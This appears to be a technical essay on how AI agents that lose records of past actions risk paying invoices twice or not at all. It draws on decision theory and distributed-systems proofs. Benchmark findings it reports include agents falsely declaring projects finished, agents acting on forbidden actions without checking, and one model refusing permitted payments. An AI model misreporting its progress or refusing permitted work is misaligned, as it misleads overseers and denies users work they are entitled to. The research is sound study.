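Some harnesses discard records of completed actions first, on the grounds that the agent can look at the results. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) have the agent label each stretch of its work as exploration or action. When space runs out, a fixed rule removes the oldest action records before removing any exploration. The rule calls no model, so the deletion can't add false statements. But the agent also writes a short description of what it learned from each exploration, which could contain errors. In their demonstration, one session completed 89 tasks in a row, over 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with separate sessions.

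The reasoning holds for the draft invoice, because the agent can check whether the file is still in the folder. For the payment, it holds only if the agent can query the payment service and does so. The method also never deletes what the user wrote, so after a long session the context could contain the exact instruction to pay the invoice but no record of the payment.

### Do agents look for what is missing?

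An agent that has lost a fact could still avoid harm by checking before it acts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EpiSEM-Bench*, tested whether agents do this. They edited the tools' answers to remove facts that determine whether an action is allowed, such as whether someone has already paid an invoice. The agent could recover these facts by querying a separate audit tool. Each of the 300 tasks came in two versions, one where the action was allowed and one where it was not.

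The ten models differed widely. In the versions where the action was forbidden, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3-14B went ahead without recovering the missing facts 74.7% and 72.0% of the time, respectively. The rate was 0.7% for GPT-6-Luna and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

GPT-6-Luna often made the opposite error and failed to take actions that were permitted. In one task it found that an invoice for €68,250 was unpaid and that an earlier payment had been reversed, but it asked for confirmation that the invoice belonged to the supplier instead of paying. Even with the audit tool, it completed only 38.7% of the permitted actions, compared with 68.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In these tests the agent could notice that a tool's answer lacked a payment status. A summary that omits the payment may leave no visible gap, so agents might check less often after compaction than they did here.

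When an agent has outdated information, checking its surroundings again helps more than reconsidering its plan. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Qwen3-14B outdated information during simulated household tasks. Four actions later, the harness either checked the surroundings again or prompted the agent to replan. Checking again raised the success rate by 13.43 percentage points, while replanning raised it by 1.49. When the information was correct, an immediate second check lowered the success rate by 8.96 points and replanning lowered it by 14.93.

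Success still rose by 10.45 points when the harness looked but hid the result from the agent, so new information doesn't explain all of the benefit of looking again. Household tasks are also very different from payments, where an agent could query the service to resolve a question that it can't resolve from its context.

### Progress files and pinned facts

Developers of long-running agents often have them keep notes in a file, which survives both compaction and the end of a session. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares such an agent to engineers working in shifts on a software project, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. ZenML's case study of Anthropic's solution describes a file named claude-progress.txt that logs completed work from one session to the next.

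Progress notes can themselves lead to lost actions. According to notes on Anthropic's post *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents in later sessions sometimes saw that work had been done and wrongly declared the whole project finished. An agent that reads "invoice paid" might similarly skip an email it still had to send.

In a later account of its harnesses, Anthropic compares compaction with a full reset, in which a new agent starts with an empty context and a handoff file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not perform well enough on long tasks with compaction alone, so Anthropic used resets. After a reset, the new agent depends entirely on the file containing enough information.

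If the model writes the file, it can record a timed-out payment as complete, as it can in a summary. The harness can avoid this by copying important facts itself and adding them to the context after each compaction, which is called pinning. Wang and colleagues pinned instructions, using a separate model call to extract them, and retention rose from 17% to over 90%.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a less compute-intensive check for identifiers such as payment references. The harness searches for each identifier in the text before and after compaction, without using a model, and records which ones the summary dropped. A search for PAY-118 would catch a summary that left the payment out, but not one that kept the reference and changed "outcome unknown" to "paid", so the harness would have to pin the status along with the reference.

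## What should an agent do if it cannot tell a first attempt from a second?

An agent that has paid a supplier's invoice and then lost every trace of the payment may read the same text as an agent that hasn't paid yet. It can't follow the rule "pay the first time and stop the second time", because it can't tell which time this is. Any rule it follows will apply both times. In the 1990s, most decision theorists who studied this problem agreed on what someone in this position should do, but not on why.

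### What the agent can tell apart

Theorists draw a decision problem as a tree that branches wherever the decision maker acts or chance intervenes. Each path through the tree is one way that events could go. An information set is a group of points in the tree that the decision maker cannot tell apart. For a language model, two points are in the same information set if the context contains the same text at both. The model is then equally likely to pay at each, because it has no other information.

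Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define a decision maker's experience at a given point as the list of information sets it has faced and actions it has taken. The decision maker has perfect recall if all the points in each information set share the same experience, and imperfect recall otherwise.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of imperfect recall. A forgetful agent can't remember an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, while an absent-minded agent can't remember whether it has made the decision. In one of the paper's examples, Bob chooses whether to turn over a coin that starts heads up. When he sees heads, he can't remember whether he has already chosen to leave it that way, so he chooses again.

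In the tree, absent-mindedness means that a single route passes through the same information set more than once. Schlegel and Sun (2025) write in *Conditional Recall* that past, present and future then no longer have an unambiguous meaning for the decision maker.

### Timeouts, restored checkpoints and summaries

An agent that sends a payment request and sees a timeout cannot tell whether the charge went through, even if it remembers everything it did, because in both cases it sent a request and got no reply.

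Restoring a checkpoint from before the payment causes absent-mindedness in the strict sense, because the agent faces the same decision again with the same text in its context. A small difference in the context, such as an attempt number added by the harness, can prevent this by letting the agent tell the attempts apart. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) similarly excludes absent-mindedness from the games it studies by assuming that players always know how many actions have taken place.

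A difference in the text helps only if the agent can interpret it. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver who can picture every intersection perfectly may still be unable to work out that he is at the seventeenth. Similarly, a timestamp of 14:32 is of little use to an agent that doesn't know when a first attempt would have happened.

Compaction can cause either kind of forgetting. If the summary records the agent's $500 payment but omits the reply, the agent has forgotten an outcome. If the summary omits the payment, and the agent could have read the same summary before paying, the agent is absent-minded. A summary that wrongly lists the invoice as paid gives the agent a false memory. An information set can represent an agent's uncertainty but not a false memory, because it always includes the true situation.

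These distinctions affect whether choosing at random can help the agent. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a result from 1957, that without absent-mindedness some fixed choice always does at least as well as any random one. An agent that remembers a timeout but can't check whether its action went through therefore only has to compare the expected loss from retrying with the expected loss from not retrying.

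Suppose a missed payment costs the company $50 in late fees, and a duplicate costs it $500 because the supplier never returns the money. If the charge already went through with probability *r*, paying again costs $500*r* on average and holding back costs $50(1 − *r*). The agent should pay again only if *r* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the agent is absent-minded, meaning it cannot tell whether it has faced this choice before, choosing at random can be better than always making the same choice.

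### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a man in a bar who is planning his drive home along a highway. He needs to take the second exit. The possible results are as follows:

- If he takes the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0.
- If he takes the second exit, he gets home, with a payoff of 4.
- If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1.

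The two intersections look the same to him, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows this will happen before he leaves the bar.

He gets 0 if he plans always to exit and 1 if he plans always to continue. He can do better by tossing a coin at each intersection, which gives him 1.25 on average. If he continues with probability *p* each time, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², or 4*p* − 3*p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

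The problem arises when he reaches an intersection and reconsiders his plan. In the simplest version he can't choose at random, so he plans to continue, for a payoff of 1. This plan takes him past both intersections, so he concludes that he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now would then give him 0 or 4, an average of 2, so he wants to exit. Yet he has learned nothing since he left the bar, where he already knew that he would reach an intersection.

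The same conflict arises when he can choose at random. With *p* = 2/3, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so when he comes to an intersection, he believes there is a 3/5 chance it is the first. If he can now pick a new *p* for the rest of the trip, his expected payoff is 3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*). This comes to 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3 and 1.8 if he switches to 1/3.

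But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at every intersection would average only 1, less than the 4/3 he had planned. The only *p* he would not want to revise in this way is 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

Part of the error is that the driver's belief about where he is depends on *p*, so he can't hold it at 3/5 while he changes *p*. A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) shows that letting the belief change with *p* is not enough, because the calculation then gives 0.53 as the best probability of continuing instead of 2/3. The commenter attributes the remaining error to counting a trip past both intersections twice, once for each decision, although the driver receives only one payoff for it.

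### Is there a paradox?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the bar and at the intersection differ but do not conflict. They argued that the driver at an intersection can decide only what to do there, and must take what he does at the other one as given. He also knows that the same reasoning applies at both. Suppose, then, that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection:

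1. If he exits now, he gets 0 with probability 3/5 and 4 with probability 2/5, for an average of 8/5.
2. If he continues now from the first intersection, he gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, for an average of 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 also gives 8/5.

The two averages are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein included this approach in their original paper and proved that it never conflicts with the best plan. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended it to games with several players and proved that a solution of this kind always exists.

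Piccione and Rubinstein's response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), accepted that this assumption removes the puzzle but denied that it is the only reasonable one. Aumann and colleagues had dismissed the idea that a driver at one intersection could control his action at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein asked why a driver should think that changing his mind now tells him nothing about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

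Each side is partly right when the decision maker is a language model. A restored model has the same weights and reads the same text, so its probability of paying is the same on both attempts. A developer who rewrites the prompt changes that probability for both. But if the model happens to choose "pay" on one attempt, this doesn't cause it to choose "pay" on the other.

The dispute barely affects what the driver should do. Piccione and Rubinstein call it obvious that he should commit to the best plan, although they cite the theorists Binmore and Lipman, who argue that a different strategy could be reasonable. Dai asks why the driver can't simply carry out the plan, either by remembering it or by working it out again at each intersection.

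Dai also notes two weaknesses in Aumann and colleagues' test. Choices that are not the best plan can pass it, and if the driver can't choose at random, neither exiting nor continuing passes, although continuing is the better plan. For an AI agent, following the plan means following a rule that the developer set before the run started.

### When should the agent pay?

The same method gives a rule for the invoice. The following calculation illustrates the rule with invented numbers and is not from the literature.

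Suppose the agent decides whether to pay and acts on its decision. Then, with probability *q*, a crash returns it once to the context it had before deciding. The crash is equally likely whether or not the agent paid, and nothing in the restored context shows that there was a crash. The agent pays with probability *p* on each attempt. The company loses *L* if the agent never pays and *D* if it pays twice.

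Without a crash, the agent misses the payment with probability 1 − *p*. With a crash, it misses the payment with probability (1 − *p*)² and pays twice with probability *p*². The expected loss is therefore:

*L*[(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *p*)²] + *Dqp*²

If *D*/*L* ≤ (1 − *q*)/(2*q*), the agent should always pay. Otherwise, the loss is lowest when:

*p* = *L*(1 + *q*) / (2*q*(*L* + *D*))

This probability is always above zero, so if a missed payment costs anything, an agent that can't tell its attempts apart should not adopt a rule of never paying.

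If crashes are rare, an agent that cannot tell a first attempt from a second should usually pay. If one run in 100 crashes, always paying is best unless a duplicate payment is more than 49.5 times as bad as a missed one. If one run in ten crashes, the limit is 4.5 times. The agent should probably always send the email and delete the draft, since repeating either usually does less harm than leaving it undone.

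If the late fee *L* is $50 and the loss from a duplicate *D* is $500, then *D* is 10*L*. If one run in ten crashes, *D* is above the limit, and the formula gives *p* = 0.5.

| Rule | Invoices never paid | Invoices paid twice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 0% | 10% | $50.00 (1.0*L*) |
| Never pay | 100% | 0% | $50.00 (1.0*L*) |
| Pay with probability 0.5 on each attempt | 47.5% | 2.5% | $36.25 (0.725*L*) |

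No company would want an agent that leaves almost half its invoices unpaid. The rule is best only because the example doesn't let the agent check with the payment service, ask anyone or keep notes. The example also treats a missed payment as final, whereas in practice the supplier would send a reminder. Under these restrictions, even the best rule saves only $13.75 per invoice compared with always paying.

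To get this saving, the agent must also make a fresh random choice on each attempt. If the checkpoint includes the state of the random number generator, the agent draws the same number both times and either pays twice or doesn't pay at all. The average loss is then $50 whatever the value of *p*. It would be safer for the harness to make the random choice, since a model prompted to pay half the time may not do so.

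### How likely is it that this is the second attempt?

A developer can work out this rule in advance without considering which attempt the agent is on, but an agent deciding in the moment may need to estimate how likely it is to be on the first or the second. Philosophers call this estimate a self-locating credence, meaning a degree of belief about where or when one is.

One way to estimate the chance that an attempt is a second attempt is to count attempts over many runs. If the chance of a crash, *q*, is 10%, the agent makes 110 attempts on average in 100 runs, and 10 of them are second attempts. The chance that the current attempt is a second attempt is therefore *q*/(1 + *q*), or 1/11. The chance that it is the first attempt in a run that will crash is also 1/11, and the chance that it is the only attempt is 9/11.

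Suppose the agent uses these figures and, as Aumann and colleagues recommend, considers changing only its present choice. It assumes it pays with probability 0.5 on the other attempt, if there is one.

1. Paying now causes a duplicate if the other attempt also pays. The probability of this is 2/11 × 1/2, or 1/11, so the expected loss is $500/11, or $45.45.
2. Holding back causes a missed payment if no other attempt pays. The probability of this is 9/11 + 2/11 × 1/2, or 10/11, so the expected loss is $50 × 10/11, which is also $45.45.

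The two losses are equal only at *p* = 0.5, so the agent reaches the same rule as the developer. Their rules also agree for other values of *q*, *L* and *D*. Unlike the driver, the agent can't change its chance of reaching a second attempt by acting differently on the first, so its credence doesn't depend on *p*.

The agent expects to lose $45.45, while the developer expected a loss of $36.25, even though the agent has learned nothing new. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains this kind of difference with a passenger whose car exits at each of two identical intersections with probability 1/2. Before the trip, the chance of passing both exits is 1/4. At an intersection, the passenger should put the chance at 1/3, because trips that pass the first exit reach two intersections and other trips reach only one. Similarly, runs with a crash contain two attempts, so they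 have twice the weight in the agent's estimate, and because these runs cost more, the agent expects a larger loss.

Another method is to count runs. Since 10% of runs crash, the agent assigns a 10% chance to being in a run that crashes and splits it equally between that run's two attempts, so the chance that this is the second attempt is 5%.

Philosophers have argued over these methods in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and she forgets the first awakening before the second. Those who count awakenings say that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/3, while those who count coin tosses say 1/2.

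Piccione and Rubinstein find both methods reasonable but show that counting runs can cost money. In a version of their example adapted to Sleeping Beauty, she can take a bet each time she wakes. She gains $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. If she counts runs, she thinks the chance of heads is 1/2 and accepts every time. She then gains $1.10 after heads but loses $2 after tails, because she wakes twice, for an average loss of 45 cents. If she thinks the chance is 1/3, she refuses the bet.

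That loss also depends on what she thinks her choice affects. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, combine the two methods with two theories of choice. An agent using causal decision theory assumes that its choice now doesn't affect what it does at other attempts. An agent using evidential decision theory treats its choice now as evidence that it chooses the same way at every attempt. An evidential reasoner who counts coin tosses would refuse the bet, because if she accepted it, she would expect to accept it twice after tails.

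The best plan always passes the agent's own test if it counts attempts and reasons causally, or counts runs and reasons evidentially. The other two combinations can lead it away from the plan. In the invoice example, the four give these results:

| How the agent estimates which attempt this is | What it assumes its choice affects | Chance of paying on each attempt | Average loss per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
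| Counts attempts | This attempt only | 50% | $36.25 |
| Counts runs | Every attempt | 50% | $36.25 |
| Counts runs | This attempt only | 91% | $45.45 |
| Counts attempts | Every attempt | 30% | $38.55 |

An agent that counts runs and varies only its present choice gives crashes too little weight and pays too often. An agent that counts attempts and assumes that its choice affects them all makes the same mistake as the driver who settles on 4/9. It gives crashes too much weight because it counts the damage of a duplicate once for each attempt.

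Even a sound combination doesn't guarantee the best plan, because Tewolde and colleagues show that worse strategies can also pass the test. In their example, a player succeeds only by going left once and right once at two decisions that look the same. A player who always takes a third option gains nothing by deviating just once, so always taking that option passes the test. This can't happen in the invoice example, because only one value of *p* passes.

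Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that no way of assigning such credences is rationally compelling, and that in practical decisions they simply reflect the agent's goals. The table fits the practical part of this view, since an agent can use either 1/11 or 5% and still follow the best rule, as long as it makes the matching assumption about what its choice affects. A developer who sets the rule in advance doesn't need to take a side.

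### An agent that doesn't suspect a restart

All these calculations assume that the agent knows it might be on a second attempt. The driver in the bar knows he is absent-minded, but an agent's restored context may contain no sign of a restart. An agent that assumes its history is complete would put the chance of a second attempt at zero and always pay, for an average loss of $50. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) describes Battleship games in which models that had lost the record of their shots fired at the same squares again and never said they couldn't tell where they had fired.

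The harness could leave a marker where it removed or reset part of the history. Schlegel and Sun study agents that know when they have forgotten something. They treat forgetting as a tool an agent might use on purpose. For example, an agent could inspect a seller's secret information and commit to forgetting it if it doesn't buy. In the invoice example, a marker would not show whether the agent had paid, but it would give it a reason to check.

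A marker also changes the decision problem, because it could let the agent recognise some first attempts as such. Piccione and Rubinstein say that the theory needs new tools for a driver who knows where he is at the first intersection but is unsure at the second. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board relaxes the assumption that every decision point belongs to exactly one information set, and constructs a case in which the best plan no longer passes the test at the moment of action. Board also shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

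The best rule is harder to work out in larger problems. The invoice calculation involves one unknown and its square, but each further restart raises the highest power by one, and each distinct decision adds another unknown. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built the first set of benchmark problems of this kind and tested several algorithms on 61 of them. Finding the best strategy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on all but tiny problems.

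The researchers therefore looked for strategies that the agent couldn't improve by changing a single choice. Regret matching, a method that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, often found them orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient methods, and its payoffs were at least as high.

### Recording the payment or making a repeat harmless

Piccione and Rubinstein rule out any external device that would help the decision maker remember, but AI agents can use one. A record that survives the restart puts the two attempts in different information sets. In the invoice example, the attempt number alone would be enough. The agent could always pay on the first attempt and never on the second, which would reduce the loss to zero.

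A real crash can also happen before the payment goes out, so the record has to show what happened to the payment. The record can be as short as "do not pay this invoice again", which is enough to prevent the duplicate. In their response to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein note that someone who can't memorise a detailed report may still remember its conclusion.

An imperfect record is still much more useful than a carefully chosen probability. If the record survives nine crashes out of ten and the agent pays whenever it sees no record, it pays twice in only 1% of runs. Its average loss is $5, compared with $36.25 for the best rule without a record.

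The alternative is to make a second payment harmless. If the agent sends the same idempotency key on both attempts, to a service that recognises it, *D* is zero. The condition for always paying then holds for every value of *q*, and the expected loss is zero. The agent still can't tell which attempt it is on, but paying is the right choice on both. This works only if the key stays the same between attempts, and the reference numbers in Zheng and colleagues' test did not.

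## Why can an agent not settle the matter by itself?

Researchers in distributed computing have proved that an agent, however capable, can duplicate or lose a payment even if it keeps careful records, exchanges extra messages with the payment service, or checks for a charge before sending another. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) surveys more than 100 such proofs and finds that they all rest on the idea that a process that sees the same thing in two situations behaves the same way in both. An agent that should pay in one situation but not in the other will therefore get at least one wrong if it can't tell them apart.

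The proofs make different assumptions about what the agent can do. The weakest applies to an agent that crashes at a bad moment and has only its own notes to consult. The strongest applies even to an agent that remembers everything and can query the service without limit.

### Paying and recording are separate steps

Suppose the harness keeps a log on disk that survives crashes, but the agent can't query the payment service, and the service doesn't recognise repeated requests. The harness has to both log the payment and make it. A crash between those two steps loses the payment if the harness logs it first and repeats it if the harness pays first, as with the queue in Confluent's documentation.

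An obvious improvement is to write two entries, "about to pay" before the payment and "paid" after it. But if the restarted agent finds only "about to pay", the crash may have come just before the payment or just after it. Further entries don't help either, for the following reason:

1. The harness writes all its entries either before or after the payment, because paying and writing are separate steps.
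2. Compare a crash immediately before the payment with a crash immediately after it. The harness wrote nothing in between, so the log is the same in both cases.
3. The restarted agent therefore does the same thing in both. If it pays, the supplier gets $1,000 in the second case. If it doesn't, the supplier gets nothing in the first.

The "about to pay" entry is still worth writing. It shows which payment is in doubt, so the agent can ask a person about that one and carry on with the rest.

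On the blog Brave New Geek, the software engineer Tyler Treat describes the same choice for programs that can acknowledge a task before or after doing it.

### A service that forgets what it has done

*Reliable Messages and Connection Establishment* (Lampson, 1993) shows that even the service making the charge cannot settle the matter unless some record of the request survives a crash. Suppose the service keeps its list of completed requests only in working memory, and the harness resends the payment request until it gets a reply. The service makes the charge, crashes, restarts with an empty list, and receives the request again. If the first delivery changed nothing that survived the crash, the service is in the same state as if the request had never arrived. It can accept the request and risk a duplicate charge, or refuse it and risk never making the charge.

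To avoid both losing and repeating messages, the service has to change something in persistent storage every time it accepts one. Lampson was writing about ordinary network connections, where a disk write for every message is impractical, so designers have to choose which error to allow. Lampson usually considers losing a message less harmful, while Treat prefers repeating it in the Brave New Geek post. They disagree partly because they were building different things. Lampson's sender at least gets a warning that a message may be lost, and Treat expects developers to make tasks safe to repeat.

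A timeout can cause this kind of doubt even without a crash. Lampson treats a timeout as a crash because the sender stops waiting and reports a failure, even though the message may have arrived or may still arrive. Under Lampson's specification, the sender can therefore receive the report "lost" for a message that got through.

If both sides can use lasting storage, a simple protocol prevents lost and repeated messages. The sender attaches an unused identifier to each message and resends it until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver accepts each identifier only once and keeps a record of it. Lampson notes that many queuing systems work this way. But for a payment, the service must save the identifier and make the charge in a single step. Otherwise the service has the same ordering problem, and a crash between the two steps can lose or repeat the charge.

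### Crashes that erase both sides' memory

*The impossibility of implementing reliable communication in the face of crashes* (Fekete, Lynch and colleagues, 1993) proves that two programs cannot make delivery between them reliable if crashes erase their memories and the link can lose messages. This holds even if they exchange messages after restarting to work out where they left off.

An earlier version of the theorem, by Lynch, Mansour and Fekete (1988), in *The Data Link Layer*, makes these assumptions:

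- A crash returns a program to one fixed starting state.
- The link can lose messages, but those that get through arrive in order. There is no limit on how long they take.
- The programs handle every message in the same way, whatever its contents.

The theorem's requirements are modest. The receiver should accept only messages that the sender sent, accept none of them twice, and eventually accept every message sent while the link stays up.

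Varghese and Jayaram, in *The Fault Span of Crash Failures*, sketch how old replies left on the link can cause a failure. In a simplified version, the agent's program sends "reset", waits for "ready", sends "pay", and waits for "paid":

1. The agent's program sends "reset", and the service answers "ready".
2. The agent's program crashes before "ready" arrives. It restarts, sends "reset" again, receives the old "ready", and sends "pay".
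3. The service crashes and restarts. It then receives "reset" and "pay", makes the charge, and sends "ready" and "paid".
4. The agent's program crashes before these replies arrive. It restarts with a new invoice and sends "reset", which the link loses.
5. It receives the old "ready", sends "pay" for the new invoice, which the link also loses, and then receives the old "paid".

The agent now moves on to the email, although the service never received a request to pay the new invoice. This is worse than losing a message that was in progress during a crash, because neither program crashed after the agent started on that invoice.

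The general proof extends this chain of crashes. After each restart, a program repeats a little more of a normal run, using messages left over from earlier restarts. Lynch and colleagues show that the chain can leave the link between the programs empty, one message undelivered, and both programs in states that match the end of a successful run. The programs must then behave as they would after the successful run. If they deliver another message, they would also do so after the successful run, where it would be one too many. If they don't, the missing message never arrives.

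Numbering the messages doesn't prevent this, because a restarted program starts its numbering over. The assumption about contents matters because the agent could reject the old "paid" in the example if each reply included the invoice number. But by Lampson's argument, a service without lasting memory could still pay the same invoice twice.

Varghese and Jayaram generalised the theorem by proving that crashes and message losses can drive any protocol without lasting memory into any combination of states that its programs could reach separately, with any sequence of old messages on the links. For example, the agent's program could be in the state it reaches after a successful payment while the service is in the state it has before any request, and the link between them could hold a reply about last month's invoice. A better network only partly helps, because crashes alone can still put the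 programs into any such combination of states even if links never lose or reorder a message.

These theorems show that a damaging sequence of crashes is possible, not that it is likely. They could apply to two agents that pass tasks to each other and keep everything in memory, but they don't apply to a payment service that keeps its records on disk.

The result changes if even a single bit of memory survives the crash. Lynch and colleagues point to an existing protocol that restarts a link correctly in that case. Varghese and Jayaram mention two other methods. A restarted program can wait until all old messages must have expired, which may take a long time on a large network. It can also mark its messages with a random number chosen after each restart, so that it can recognise old replies. The number has to be different each time, so the generator can't start from the machine's address, which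 would produce the same number after every crash.

### A request that is still on its way

Now suppose that the agent never crashes, remembers everything it has done, and can look at the service's list of charges whenever it likes. Li proves that it can still fail if a request can take effect after it has timed out. The proof compares two worlds in which the $500 request times out:

- **Never executed:** the request disappeared, and the service will never make the charge.
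- **Still on its way:** the service will make the charge some time after the timeout.

In both worlds the agent sees a timeout and then a list with no charge on it. The proof assumes that the service doesn't recognise repeats and that the agent's choices depend only on what it observes. It then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that in the "never executed" world the agent always completes the task within a time *T* after the timeout.
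2. The only way to complete it there is to send the payment again, so the agent does this by time *T*.
3. Let λ be the longest time a new charge takes to appear on the list. In the "still on its way" world, suppose the original request takes effect more than *T* + λ after the timeout. Up to time *T*, every query gives the same answer as in the "never executed" world.
4. The agent therefore sends the payment again in this world too. The original request then takes effect as well, and the supplier gets $1,000.

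For example, if the agent always resends within 10 minutes and the list can be 2 minutes out of date, any original request that takes effect more than 12 minutes after the timeout causes a duplicate. Checking the list more often during those 10 minutes does not prevent this.

Choosing at random doesn't help either, for the same reason as in Khan's proof about repeated approvals. The agent is equally likely to resend whether or not its first attempt worked, so in one of those cases it fails at least half the time.

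An agent can always avoid a duplicate payment by never resending the request, but then it never pays if the first request was lost. A more capable model may be better at recognising and reporting this situation, but it can't complete the task safely both when the request was lost and when it went through.

The agent can settle the matter if the delay has a known limit. If every request either takes effect within a time Δ of the timeout or never does, the agent can wait for Δ + λ, check the list, and resend only if the charge is missing. Li notes that few services publish such a limit. Guessing one is risky when delays vary widely. Li simulated delays from 40 seconds to two hours, and the distribution used implies that about 13% of the delayed requests would take effect after more than an hour.

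### How the Two Generals problem differs

Engineers often use the Two Generals problem to explain the difficulty. Two armies are camped on either side of an enemy, and their generals must attack together or not at all. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

No exchange of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose one could, and take the shortest exchange that works. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message doesn't arrive. The exchange would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest.

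Each general must be certain that the other will act, but a payment service doesn't have to know whether the agent received its reply. If the harness keeps sending the same request to a service that doesn't charge again for repeats, the service makes one charge as long as one request gets through. The agent needs only one acknowledgement to move on to the email. If the network loses that acknowledgement, the email goes out later, but the number of charges stays the same.

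### Exactly-once delivery and exactly-once effect

Engineers disagree about whether exactly-once delivery is possible. The Brave New Geek post says that it is impossible and that anyone selling a message queue that promises it is either lying or doesn't understand distributed systems. Readers replied that such products exist and work well.

One of the post's arguments is weak. To show that a network can't deliver every message exactly once, it relies partly on a theorem that assumes the network does, as one reader pointed out. The theorem, from *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985), shows that programs trying to agree on a yes-or-no value may never finish if one of them can fail and messages can take any length of time.

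The post's conclusion still holds for a network that loses messages, because a sender that resends until it gets an acknowledgement may deliver the request twice.

But a request can arrive twice and take effect only once. Treat accepts this and calls it "faking" exactly-once delivery, which developers do by making repeated operations harmless or discarding the duplicates. One reader replied that companies selling queues had always used "exactly once" to mean this. So the dispute is largely about whether to count how often the request reaches the service (exactly-once delivery) or how often the service makes the charge (an exactly-once effect).

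Brooker argues in *Exactly-Once Delivery May Not Be What You Want* that most builders of such systems need each task to take effect exactly once, rather than be delivered exactly once. The article starts with a proposed queue that deletes each message when handing it to a worker, so that no two workers can receive the same one. If a worker takes a payment task from this queue and crashes before paying, no other worker will receive the task, so the supplier is not paid even though the queue delivered the task once.

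Brooker also describes a case where duplicate deliveries do no harm. A restaurant numbers each pizza order. If a worker leaves partway through an order, a second worker may bake and deliver it again. The customer checks the number and accepts only one pizza, though the restaurant may have baked two. An exactly-once guarantee therefore applies only to effects that someone checks for duplicates. A payment service, for example, might charge an account once but email a receipt for each request it gets. Brooker knows of no solution that works for every kind of side effect, and suspects that none exists.

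### What gets around the proofs

Each proof stops applying when one of its assumptions is false. The table shows four ways to make an assumption false for the invoice, all of which depend on something outside the agent.

| What is available | How the agent pays safely | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A shared transaction, which makes several changes together or not at all | The payment and its record go into one database in a single step | The payment happens at an outside bank, whose records are not part of the transaction |
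| A service that the agent can query | After a restart, the agent looks for the charge and pays only if it is missing | The first request is still on its way, or the service's answer is out of date |
| A service that discards repeats | The harness resends the request with the same identifier until it gets a reply | The identifier changes between attempts, or the service has deleted its record of it |
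| A known limit on delay | The agent waits until the limit has passed, then queries the service | The service publishes no limit, or the payment can't wait |

Discarding repeats also works when the first request is still on its way. The agent can send a second request without waiting, because both carry the same identifier and whichever arrives second is discarded.

A limit on delay can also reduce how much a service has to store. In *Correctness of At-Most-Once Message Delivery Protocols*, Lampson, Lynch and Søgaard-Andersen analyse a protocol in which the sender timestamps each message and both sides keep their clocks nearly synchronised. The receiver can discard its records of messages older than the maximum delay, because any such message has either arrived already or never will. Apart from the clock, the receiver keeps only one value in lasting storage, a time somewhat in the future,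 and it accepts no message stamped later than that time until it has moved the value forward.

Suppose a payment service using this protocol has saved the time 14:10 and crashes at 14:03. After restarting, it refuses every request stamped 14:10 or earlier. It had accepted nothing with a later stamp, so it can't make the same charge twice. But it also refuses a new request stamped 14:05, so the protocol guarantees only at-most-once delivery. The agent can tell from a refusal that the service crashed, but not whether it made the charge before the crash.

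## How does idempotency make a second attempt harmless?

An agent doesn't need to know whether its first attempt worked if a second one can do no harm. Some operations are safe to repeat as they are. Others, such as payments and emails, become safe if the service can recognise a repeated request.

### Operations that are safe to repeat as they are

Requests that describe a result, such as setting an invoice's status to "paid", are naturally idempotent. In HTTP, the protocol behind most online services, PUT and DELETE requests are idempotent, but POST requests, which services commonly use to create things such as payments, are not (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard).

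This protects the agent only if nobody else changes the same data between the two attempts. Suppose that it updates the company's invoice records after paying:

1. The agent sets the invoice's status to "paid". The service saves the change and crashes before replying.
2. A colleague finds an error in the invoice and sets the status to "disputed".
3. The agent sends its request again, and the status goes back to "paid".

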